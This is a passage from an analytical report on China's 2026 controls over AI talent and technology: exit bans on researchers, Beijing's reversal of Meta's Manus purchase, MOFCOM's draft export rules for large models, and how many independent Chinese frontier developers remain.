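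The measures can also be combined. A DeepSeek researcher invited to a conference in Singapore might need an agency's permission and then have to collect their passport from High-Flyer. Even then, another authority could still impose an exit ban.

### Who can be stopped under the September rules

Premier Li Qiang signed the new regulation, which has 19 articles and which the government published on July 31, 2026. Most of it concerns travel safety, foreigners entering China and agencies that handle visa applications. Articles 3 and 4 of the State Council's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) set out when the authorities can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving:

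| Ground | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention as an administrative penalty for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the government of the person's home province | 6 months to 3 years after returning |
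| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another central government department | Not specified |
| False documents or statements in an application to travel | Immigration authorities | Not specified |

The third ground matters most for AI researchers. Song and Guan stress that it requires a violation, so the authorities may not use it to stop people merely because of their occupation or employer. Article 4 does not mention any industry, although Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, wrote that the rules specifically target people working in batteries, rare earths and AI.

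The threshold for the third ground is still low. The first ground applies only after someone has served a penalty, but the third requires no earlier penalty or conviction, only a department's finding that the violation "may" endanger security. Sinocism's English translation of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) includes violations of "other regulations", which leaves the list open. The clause also covers more people whenever MOFCOM adds a technology to its export-control lists.

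Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether speaking to someone abroad, giving them remote access or carrying a laptop across the border could count as transferring controlled technology. They single out employees who plan to join a foreign competitor and whole teams that move abroad. Companies that follow this advice will start checking their researchers' travel plans, even if no official has asked them to.

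The ground concerning false statements could also affect job-seekers. Immigration officers could refuse an engineer permission to leave for an interview at a foreign laboratory if the engineer had told them the trip was a holiday. The officers would not have to show that any technology was at risk.

Under Article 6, the body that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and available remedies. It can withhold all of this if disclosure might affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could easily apply to a frontier researcher, who might learn of the ban only at the airport and never find out why. The rules create no special appeal. Under China's general law on administrative reconsideration, someone who challenges a ministry's decision applies to that same ministry, so an independent review is hard to get at the first stage.

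The authorities already had broad powers to stop people from leaving China. Article 12 of the parent law, reproduced in CECC's *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), lets central government departments bar citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests, even if they have committed no violation. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises on trade controls, reads Article 4 of the new rules as a clear legal basis for bans like the one reported on Manus's chief executive in March 2026, although that ban came six months before the rules took effect. The main changes are that the rules explicitly mention technology security, give MOFCOM a defined role and normally require written reasons.

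Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens, and China does not recognise dual nationality. A returning researcher who has become an American citizen would therefore fall under the provisions for foreigners. CISTEC notes that the parent law allows the authorities to stop foreigners from leaving China if they are suspects or defendants in criminal cases, which might include export control cases.

The rules do not require AI staff at private companies, or their spouses and children, to get approval before each trip. The rules therefore do not confirm Bloomberg's reports. If the reports are accurate, agencies are imposing the approval system through separate, unpublished instructions.

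### The official explanation

Officials from the justice ministry, the police ministry and the immigration administration explained the rules in Xinhua's *三部门负责人就《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》答记者问* (2026). They said some people had left China in violation of the rules and then illegally transferred technology abroad. They also presented the requirement for written reasons as a protection for travellers. On September 11, the state news site 中国网 said in a headline that it was a misreading to think travel would become harder for ordinary people.

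That rebuttal doesn't rule out travel limits on AI researchers, because a rule can restrict a few hundred specialists without affecting tourists. None of these official statements confirms or denies the approval requirement that Bloomberg described.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the rules gave China a "wide remit" and that outsiders would learn how China used it only from actual cases. The New Indian Express published his comments in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) on the day the rules took effect. The national security exception makes such cases harder to find, since even the person affected may not receive an explanation.

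### Nuclear scientists and state executives

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and managers of state-owned companies. 吳 (2026) notes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that these controls sometimes affected families too. The requirement for AI executives' spouses and children therefore has a precedent, but it extends the practice to private companies.

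Managers of state-owned companies usually count as public officials. Officials can face rules on private travel, their employers may keep their passports, and they may have to report when a spouse or child moves abroad. These rules vary by position, but people can find out which ones apply before they accept a job. Because the state controls the employer, it can enforce the rules through promotion and dismissal.

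Researchers at DeepSeek hold no public office, and some may have joined before anyone considered the company strategically important. The government has not published a list of AI jobs that carry travel limits, so it has to contact individuals directly or ask their private employers to do so. This gives officials flexibility but makes it hard for researchers and companies to predict who will be restricted.

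Nuclear weapons scientists work with state-owned secrets at state-run sites, whereas DeepSeek publishes much of its work in papers and model weights. The valuable knowledge it hasn't published is mostly in its researchers' heads, including which experiments failed, how to recognise a training run that is going wrong, and what the company plans to try next. Restricting travel protects that knowledge better than restricting documents would, but it also stops researchers from learning similar things from people abroad.

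### How many people, and how often the answer is no

Nobody outside the government appears to know how many people need approval. DeepSeek had about 130 employees in March 2025, according to The Decoder, and only some of those in research and development faced limits. Alibaba is far larger. Bloomberg's sources did not say how many of its staff the agencies had selected, but they expected the list to grow.

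The criteria are also unclear. "Strategically important" could mean people who know how a particular model works, people whose departure would hurt a company, or people who are famous. A famous founder may know less about the training code than an engineer unknown outside the company. If officials choose by job title, they will restrict some people with little to reveal and miss others who could reproduce a model abroad.

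The severity of the travel limits is hard to judge because no figures have been published on applications, approvals or waiting times. It is also unclear which agency decides. A system that approved most requests within a week would mainly let the state track where its top researchers were going, while one that refused most requests, or took months to answer them, would work much like a ban. Even a high approval rate could be misleading, because people who expected a refusal might not apply.

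### Departures to foreign laboratories

The travel limits affect a small part of Chinese AI researchers' movement. Tech Buzz China and the China Research Collective found that about 79 percent of people who earn AI doctorates in China stay there. About 605 people earned one in 2025, so at that rate about 480 will work in China and 125 will go abroad.

Those 125 people are new graduates, while the reported limits cover founders, executives and leading researchers. Most future emigrants will therefore leave before any agency considers them important enough to restrict, as many Chinese researchers now in American laboratories did. Seven of the first 11 publicly known hires at Meta's superintelligence laboratory were of Chinese origin. Many of its early recruits came from OpenAI, Apple, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Chinese travel limits could not have stopped Meta from hiring people who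 already worked in California.

The limits can stop a foreign company from hiring senior staff directly from DeepSeek or Alibaba and moving them abroad. This protects small developers most. If ten senior researchers had left DeepSeek in early 2025, it would have lost almost 8 percent of its staff, and perhaps a much larger share of its knowledge. Alibaba could replace ten people more easily. The limits make such losses less likely, which may help some series of frontier models continue.

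The travel limits could also encourage researchers to leave earlier. Bloomberg suggested that specialists with international ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. A doctoral student who hopes to work abroad has a reason to go before becoming well known. Over time, China could keep more of its established researchers but lose more of their likely successors.

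### Start-ups founded abroad

A Chinese researcher who wants to start a company in Singapore would normally need to go there to hire people, meet investors and open an office. Travel limits make this harder for anyone already on the list. Some of these researchers will start their companies in China instead, and others will stay with their current employers. Both choices keep their skills in the country, but only starting a company could add another Chinese AI developer.

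Bloomberg's sources said that well-known start-up founders were among those affected, so founding a company in China also has a new drawback. A senior engineer at Alibaba with a daughter at university in London might prefer to remain a less prominent employee if leading a successful start-up meant that his wife needed permission to visit her. The restrictions, meant to protect China's start-ups, may therefore discourage some people from founding them.

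The limits also make it harder to raise money. A founder who cannot be sure of getting permission to travel will struggle to meet investors in the Gulf or Europe at short notice. That makes Chinese funds and platforms more important at a time when Beijing is already restricting American investment.

### Know-how that nobody writes down

Published papers describe methods that worked, but they rarely explain how long it took to make them work, which settings caused a training run to fail, or which promising idea failed after a month of work. Researchers learn this by working together, talking at conferences and visiting other laboratories. Video calls can replace some of these meetings, but people may be less open on a call that their employer or government could be monitoring.

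Li, a researcher at the Singapore school RSIS, calls this unwritten knowledge "the tacit layer" in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). Li expects elite researchers, founders and executives to keep moving between countries because they have connections and money, but expects students and mid-career engineers to find it harder. The reported Chinese limits, however, apply to elites first. Together, American visa restrictions and Chinese travel limits could reduce international contact for both groups.

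Less contact with foreign laboratories would make Chinese developers rely more on one another. Researchers who move between DeepSeek, ByteDance and Xiaomi take methods and habits with them. This helps weaker laboratories catch up and could keep more companies near the frontier. But it could also make the companies more alike, and so more likely to share flaws.

### Researchers who might return

Returning researchers have been important to China's laboratories, though less so than the common picture of foreign-trained founders suggests. DeepSeek's core research team studied entirely in China. Among the researchers in Tech Buzz China's database, the largest overseas connection is with Microsoft Research Asia, which is in Beijing. But according to the database, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is unusual among founders of top laboratories in having no known experience at a Western laboratory.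 If fewer people with Western laboratory experience return, China could have fewer potential founders.

At least five senior researchers returned to China in 2025 and 2026 from American laboratories or closely connected careers, including people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The first reports about DeepSeek's passports therefore did not stop senior returns altogether. The figures are too early to show the effect of the wider limits, because Tech Buzz China published them on May 29, 2026, only three days after Bloomberg's report.

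The effect may take years to appear. Researchers who go abroad after a Chinese doctorate typically return seven to ten years later. Most of those returning in 2026 would have left between 2016 and 2019, when far fewer people earned such degrees. The 2025 class is about 7.9 times as large as the 2015 class, which implies about 77 people in 2015. If 21 percent of each class went abroad, about 16 people would have left in 2015 and 127 in 2025.

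The 2025 group would be due back between 2032 and 2035. By then, its most successful members could be the people a Chinese laboratory would want to hire and whose travel an agency would want to restrict. Someone with a working spouse, a house or children in California would have to consider whether the family could travel freely after moving to China. The deterrent could therefore be strongest for the senior people China most wants back.

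Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, warns in comments reported by Prior that companies cannot easily replace a process engineer who is unable to fly, or who refuses an overseas job for fear of an indefinite ban. Chinese AI developers that want foreign customers face the same problem, since their best engineers may be unable to visit clients while competitors' engineers may be free to do so.

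### Moving between employers inside China

Travel limits do not stop a researcher from leaving Alibaba for Moonshot or starting a company in Shanghai. They may make such moves more common, because people who cannot accept an offer from California still want higher pay, more chips or a chance to run their own team. The founding teams of Baichuan, MiniMax and StepFun each came largely from a single earlier employer, and the September rules do not prevent another group from leaving together in the same way.

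The travel limits may benefit the large platforms most. ByteDance and Tencent face less foreign competition for senior researchers, and they can offer high salaries and plenty of computing power. A researcher who would once have gone to an American company might instead join one of these platforms, which are already ahead. DeepSeek can now afford to compete with them, but StepFun and other poorer laboratories could lose staff.

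A ban on hiring between Chinese laboratories would affect the number of developers much more than travel limits do, because it would stop experienced teams from leaving to start new laboratories. There is no sign of such a ban so far, and former DeepSeek researchers have taken leading jobs at two of its rivals.

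## Controls on moving companies and models abroad

Travel limits apply to individuals, but a company can move its code, staff and ownership abroad. Manus did this in 2025, and Beijing's response set the main precedent for other Chinese AI founders. In October 2026 the government proposed controls on the models themselves.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Its founders developed the agent in China, launched it in March 2025 and moved the company's headquarters to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

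MOFCOM said in January 2026 that it would examine whether Manus's sale to Meta complied with China's rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. A reported exit ban on Manus's chief executive followed in March, and on April 27 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to unnamed sources in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

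In July, Graylin and colleagues noted reports that Tencent was buying Manus for more than Meta had offered. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that by October Manus was independent and had raised more than $500 million. It was also reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily.

The NDRC's investment-review office issued the April order under measures that took effect in January 2021. The measures cover direct and indirect purchases that give a foreign investor control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies. The office can make the parties reverse a deal that has already closed. The law firm Withers called the order the first public blocking of a foreign acquisition on economic security grounds.

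Manus was a Singapore company when Meta bought it, but the NDRC must still have regarded the purchase as an investment in China, probably because the founders had developed the technology there. Other founders could infer that Beijing can intervene in the sale of a Chinese-built product even after the company has moved its headquarters abroad and the sale has closed. Founders who hope to sell to an American company now have a reason to start abroad, before writing any code in China.

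Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so its sale would not have transferred a line of frontier models out of China. If Beijing blocked even that sale, it would almost certainly block an American purchase of Moonshot or StepFun. Blocking such sales protects Chinese developers from foreign takeover but leaves Chinese platforms as the most likely buyers of any developer that fails.

In early June 2026 China issued rules tightening control over overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. The NDRC had used its power over foreign investment to stop the sale of Manus almost a year after the company left China. The new rules seem to let officials intervene earlier, when founders set up a foreign parent company and transfer their technology to it. No AI developer is known to have been refused permission under the new rules.

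### The July meetings and the three tiers

In June and early July, MOFCOM led meetings with technology companies about limiting foreign access to China's best models, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, as did NDRC officials. They discussed closed and open models, including some unreleased ones. One source said officials also raised the possibility of making it an offence under the national security law to steal or leak AI technology, and of restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Two sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

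On July 21 the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Neither newspaper reported a decision.

A proposal from a legal scholar gave an idea of what the controls might look like. In May the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, where Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe them:

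- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to complete a filing.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would come under export controls.
- Developers would normally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would publish it only in a limited way.

The proposal had no legal force, but it addressed a problem with open weights. A developer cannot recall them after publishing them, and neither the developer nor the regulator can see who has modified them. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use them at a dangerous scale.

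That argument is weaker for smaller groups. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits each. That is slightly more than the memory of one server with eight H200s, so two such servers could run the model, and a criminal group could rent them.

### What the October draft covers

On October 16, 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The catalogue dates from 2001. MOFCOM explained in 2025 that companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones, but can export unlisted technologies freely.

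The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code. It would restrict exports of some chip designs, the high-speed connections used in large computing clusters, and technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

The draft's export controls on large models depend first on training data. Chinese law gives special protection to "core" and "important" data. The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on core data and restrict exports of those trained on important data, whatever their size, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. A developer that wants foreign customers therefore has a reason to keep sensitive government data out of its main model.

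The restrictions can also cover a model that reaches 10²⁶ calculations in training, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as above the parameter threshold. That threshold is easier to reach than the computing one. By the earlier estimate for 10,000 H200s, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters might take 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, about a quarter of the computing threshold.

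The rankings used for the top-ten test may measure performance, use or efficiency, but the draft does not identify which rankings count, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. A small model could qualify if it were popular enough.

### When using a Chinese model abroad is an export

MOFCOM's draft applies when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign bank that sends questions to Alibaba's Qwen4-Max through an API receives only answers, so the draft would not treat this as an export. Alibaba would need a licence to install the same model on the bank's servers in Frankfurt. The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model, based on the ministry's answers to Xinhua on the day of the announcement.

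| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app, API or other online service | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not an export of the model |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Licence, almost automatic |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
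| Customer's servers abroad | Export that needs an ordinary licence |

The exemption for public technology does not cover the first release of new weights. Moonshot would not need permission for copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation, but it would need a licence to publish a new model of that size. The ministry describes the procedure as "export on declaration", so it should cause little delay. Officials would still learn of each major release in advance and could object.

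The exclusion of online services matters most to the younger developers. Graylin and colleagues found that foreign demand had become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories, because text models earn little at home. Alibaba and Tencent could pay for model development from their other businesses if Beijing cut off foreign users, but Moonshot and MiniMax could not. A broad ban on foreign access, one of the options Reuters reported in July, might well have reduced the number of frontier developers.

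A less noticed part of the draft could favour large companies by simplifying licences for Chinese developers that build and run their own computing centres abroad. Start-ups usually rent machines from foreign owners. Researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked whether training or running models on such machines would count as an export, according to Reuters' source. If it does, many frontier training runs would need MOFCOM's permission, because developers rely heavily on Nvidia hardware held by partners abroad. A platform with its own foreign data centres could get that permission more easily than a start-up such as StepFun.

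The draft is milder than Chen's proposal. Both divide technology into free, controlled and forbidden categories, but the draft requires a licence that is granted almost automatically, whereas Chen wanted a security assessment before a frontier model's release. The draft also bans models based on their training data or intended use and sets no limit on the general capability of published models, so a very capable model trained on ordinary data could still be published.

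The official announcement makes the July press reports more credible. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that officials had begun preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and had consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said the ministries had revised several AI entries after hearing from industry. The result also fits one explanation Graylin and colleagues gave for the laboratories' denials, which was that Beijing was planning something narrower than an end to open weights.

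### Registration while the list is pending

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the draft list, even if they had already begun the transfer. They must name the recipient, the country, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. The announcement mentions no approval step. A ministry spokesperson said the purpose of registration was to learn about demand for such exports and prevent risks.

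Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner or controller, as Manus did. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at the firm BZW, said the requirement could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). A founder who wanted to repeat Manus's move with a listed technology would now have to tell the ministry first.

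Yuyuan Tantian reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the procedure within six days, then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. Stories in other outlets, including *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), rely on that one account, which was written to reassure the market and does not mention how many companies applied or whether any had difficulty. DeepSeek's models were already available abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026), so registration did not give the company its first access to foreign markets.

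Public comments on the list closed on November 15, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December 2026, so the thresholds could still change. The previous revision took more than six months, from a draft in January 2025 to publication that July. Registration will continue until the new catalogue takes effect.

### How open weights help new developers

Open weights make it much cheaper to start an AI company. Suppose a start-up wants to adapt a published model with 100 billion active parameters, using 10 billion tokens of legal documents. Under the assumptions used earlier for the H200, this takes:

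6 × 100 billion × 10 billion = 6 × 10²¹ calculations

About 400 H200s could do that in ten hours. Pre-training the model on 40 trillion tokens would take 4,000 times as much computing. The start-up can therefore sell a product without a frontier developer's budget.

A well-funded rival can also learn from a model it downloads. Its engineers can see how the developer arranged the model's layers, run experiments that an API would not allow, and use the model to produce training data for a new one. They still can't see everything they would need to repeat the work, because developers seldom publish their training data and code, as Stanford HAI notes. But these methods help the rival reach the frontier sooner, which can add another lineage of frontier models.

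Most companies that start this way will not add one. The legal start-up's model is a derivative, so the company depends on the original developer for the next base model. If that developer stops publishing, the start-up can keep using the old weights, but its product will fall behind. It then has to switch to another open model or raise enough money to pre-train its own. Its model may also have inherited flaws that the company cannot find or repair.

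Publishing a model's weights can also reduce its developer's revenue, because any cloud company can then host the model and compete on price, as happened with DeepSeek's R1. If a dozen companies sell access to the same model, its developer may struggle to pay for the next training run. Open weights could therefore support thousands of AI businesses while fewer companies do their own pre-training.

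The state has its own reasons to encourage open releases. Cheung and Wang note that Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to a published model, and that government and military users can run it offline with classified data. These benefits do not depend on which company made the model, so they give Beijing little reason to prefer a single supplier.

### Why Moonshot published and Alibaba did not

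Chinese developers differ in whether they release the weights of their latest models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, a week after the draft appeared, and the weights became public on November 4. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights.

There is no evidence that the state ordered either choice. In July, before registration existed, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch. The gap for K3.1 Pro was 12 days, so if Moonshot had to register, registration caused no visible delay.

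According to The Next Web, Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The change fits Beijing's concern about AI-generated malicious code, but Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. The company must also have begun training the model before the draft came out, though it could have heard about the plans earlier.

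Alibaba has commercial reasons to withhold its best model, and it kept Qwen 3 Max closed well before the July meetings. In January 2026, Chinese media reports summarised by Cheung and Wang said that Alibaba engineers who wanted to publish all the weights disagreed with managers who cared more about API income. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba's closed models were a business decision. Official pressure remains possible, since Alibaba took part in the MOFCOM talks, but the draft gives the company little reason to withhold weights because a licence to publish them would be almost automatic.

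Moonshot needs publicity abroad more than Alibaba does. A manager at Zhipu, which is in a similar position to Moonshot, said DeepSeek's R1 had persuaded the company not to keep its flagship model closed. He said publishing the weights could make Zhipu famous and bring in paying API customers, and that many Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API unless it did so.

If Moonshot became as large and well known as Alibaba, it might also stop publishing its best models. Companies that build on Kimi would then be in the same position as those that build on Qwen, which cannot download its newest flagship. The risk to both groups is smaller as long as several developers keep publishing strong models, because companies can switch from one family to another.

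## How many independent developers remain, and why

Companies can switch between model families only while several developers keep training their own strong base models. In early December 2026, China had five such developers under a moderately strict definition, two or three under stricter definitions, and at least twelve under one that ignores test scores.

### The count

A developer counts here if it trains its own base model, has released a model within the past twelve months, and has a model within 15 points of the best Chinese one on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking firm, launched that version on October 27. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of the score, so developers can't easily train their models to pass them.

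The choice of 15 points is a judgement. At the launch, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A developer 15 points behind the best Chinese model therefore trails it by slightly more than Moonshot trailed the best model in the world.

| Developer | Latest model with a result | Index score | Points behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | M4, December 2026 | 47 | 0 |
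| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 47 | 0 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.4, late 2026 | 42 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 32 | 15 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Coding test only | – |

The scores for MiniMax and Moonshot come from IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Zhipu's score comes from Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), and DeepSeek's comes from the October launch.

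Alibaba's place is provisional and depends on FrontierCode, a coding test worth 15 percent of the index. The test measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. All five developers scored within 8 points of one another on it. MiniMax's M4 scored 33 percent, GLM-5.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash each scored 28, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 26. Moonshot, which is joint first on the overall index, had the lowest score, with 25 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

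DeepSeek, the country's best-funded start-up, only just qualifies. A limit of 14 points would exclude it because of a single score for one of its lighter models. MiniMax's position depends even more on the date. Its earlier M3 scored 19, which would have missed the limit by 13 points shortly before MiniMax tied for first place.

The next table shows how the count changes with the rule.

| Rule | Number | Developers |
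|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the world's best model in October | 2 | MiniMax, Moonshot |
| Within 5 points of the best Chinese model | 3 | The same, plus Zhipu |
| Within 15 points of the best Chinese model | 5 | The same, plus DeepSeek and Alibaba |
| A place in some outside ranking during 2026 | At least 7 | The same, plus Tencent and Xiaomi |
| Own base model and recent activity, whatever the score | At least 12 | The same, plus ByteDance, Baidu, Huawei, StepFun and Meituan |

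ByteDance's absence from the first four rows reflects the limits of the evidence more than the company's standing. ByteDance reaches people mainly through its own apps, and it was discussing spending up to $70 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tech Buzz China. That is more than four times what DeepSeek raised in its October round. Six is the better main count for readers who think ByteDance obviously belongs at the frontier.

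The count also depends on the version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model scored 55 on the previous version, where the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the world leader, compared with 12 on version 5. Easier tests produce closer scores. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored Moonshot and Xiaomi at 54 and DeepSeek at 52, so a five-point rule would have included all three.

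Users see even smaller differences. Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. In its ranking for November 16 to 22, reported by IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. Moonshot's older Kimi K3 had 1,488, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max 1,484 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,482. By the standard Elo formula, Gemini's 39-point lead over Kimi K3 means it would win about 56 percent of votes between the two, and Kimi K3's 4-point lead over Qwen means it would win just over half. Arena measures which answers people prefer, which may have little to do with whether a model can finish a day's programming.

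### What has changed since 2023

No single index covers both years, so a comparison with 2023 is possible only under the loosest counting rule. By the end of that year, eleven of the companies discussed here had released their own base models: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Baichuan. Since then, 01.AI and Baichuan have left the group and StepFun, Xiaomi and Meituan have joined, bringing the total to twelve. Neither total includes SenseTime or iFlytek, which also trained large models in 2023.

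The number of serious developers has hardly changed in three years, although the number of lesser ones has fallen. Graylin and colleagues saw more than 100 models on show at Shanghai's annual AI conference in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. They describe consolidation as well advanced, with some regional champions surviving. Many of the missing models were probably derivatives, or general-purpose models that were never close to the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2025) counted more than a dozen developers, most of them Chinese, that were only months behind the world leaders in the third quarter of 2025.

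Chinese developers were also further behind American ones in 2023. Artificial Analysis (2025) estimated that the American lead had fallen from more than a year to less than three months by mid-2025. The lead has since grown again. In August 2026, BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models were about seven months behind. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI use different methods, so the size of the increase is only approximate.

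### Why 01.AI and Baichuan left

01.AI gave up first. In January 2025 its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, told the Chinese outlet LatePost that the company still wanted to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) but had to survive first. Its model and infrastructure teams went to Alibaba, which had invested in the company. The rest of 01.AI switched from consumer apps to business customers and, according to Qian, mainly used DeepSeek's models to build tools for them. Baichuan, also backed by Alibaba, concentrated on health care from 2025.

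Cost is a good explanation for both exits, though the price of one training run is not. Suppose a developer trains a model with 66 billion active parameters, as many as MiniMax's M4, on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × 66 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations

Under the assumptions used earlier for the H200, the run would take 10,000 chips about 46 days, or 11 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, it would cost about $33 million, or about 5 percent of what MiniMax raised when it went public. But the developer also has to pay for experiments and failed runs, and these costs recur with each new model. MiniMax went from M2.5 to M4 in less than a year, and a start-up without much revenue may be unable to keep paying for new models at that pace even if it can afford one good one.

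Competition made that spending harder to justify. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, both with open weights, so 01.AI could offer its customers a better model than its own without paying to train one. The pressure has continued: when DeepSeek previewed V4 on April 24, 2026, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell about 9 percent while the Hong Kong market rose. DeepSeek then cut the price of V4-Pro by 75 percent from June 1.

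American chip controls raised costs for every Chinese developer, so they can't explain why these two companies left frontier development and Moonshot stayed. The Chinese state probably had little to do with their exit. Both companies already had public products, and most of the controls that might have hurt them came later: Beijing's H200 permits at the end of 2025 and the reported limits on American investors in 2026. No local government rescued either company's frontier work, which suggests that officials weren't trying to keep as many frontier developers as possible.

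### Why Xiaomi and others came in

The new entrants are mostly companies that already had money and customers. Xiaomi sells phones, cars and household appliances, and its MiMo V2.5 Pro shared first place among the world's open-weight models in April 2026. Meituan, which trains the LongCat models, runs China's largest food-delivery service. Xiaohongshu, a social media app, published a base model called dots.llm1 in June 2025. In July 2026, AFP reported that a Xiaohongshu system had earned a perfect score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The count excludes Xiaohongshu because a mathematics contest does not measure general ability.

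StepFun, a start-up with strong backing from Shanghai, is the exception. State money may well be part of the reason it still trains its own models, but that money has not helped it reach the top group.

Competition best explains why the other companies began developing models. If customers start ordering dinner through an AI agent, the agent's owner can decide which restaurants and delivery services they see. Large apps are already guarding against this. WeChat, Taobao and Alipay all restricted an agent based on ByteDance's Doubao when it tried to act inside them, according to Tech Buzz China. Meituan and Xiaomi therefore have a reason to own a capable model even if selling access to it never makes a profit.

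The state played an indirect part in these entries. It kept Western chatbots out, and it had put Xiaomi on the "national team" in 2019, though for smart-home products. A company with Xiaomi's revenue could overcome the chip obstacle more easily than Baichuan could. As a result, two consumer companies and one start-up that relies partly on public funds have replaced two start-ups in the field. Future newcomers are more likely to resemble Meituan than DeepSeek in 2023.

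### How independent the five are

Tencent and Alibaba hold overlapping stakes that connect all five developers, so counting developers with common shareholders as one would leave China with a single frontier lineage. But these companies compete hard on price. MiniMax charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens for M4, which is 60 to 69 percent less than the $2 and $10 charged for Kimi K3.1 Pro by a company with the same two large shareholders.

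The developers also borrow one another's methods. Most large Chinese models now use a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into many parts and uses only a few for each token. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and activates about 2.4 percent of them for each token. It also uses sparse attention, which reduces computation by using only selected parts of a long text. American developers use similar techniques, and models with the same design can still learn different things from different data. Shared designs are a weakness mainly when a technique has a flaw, like the one ByteDance's researchers found in DeepSeek's models.

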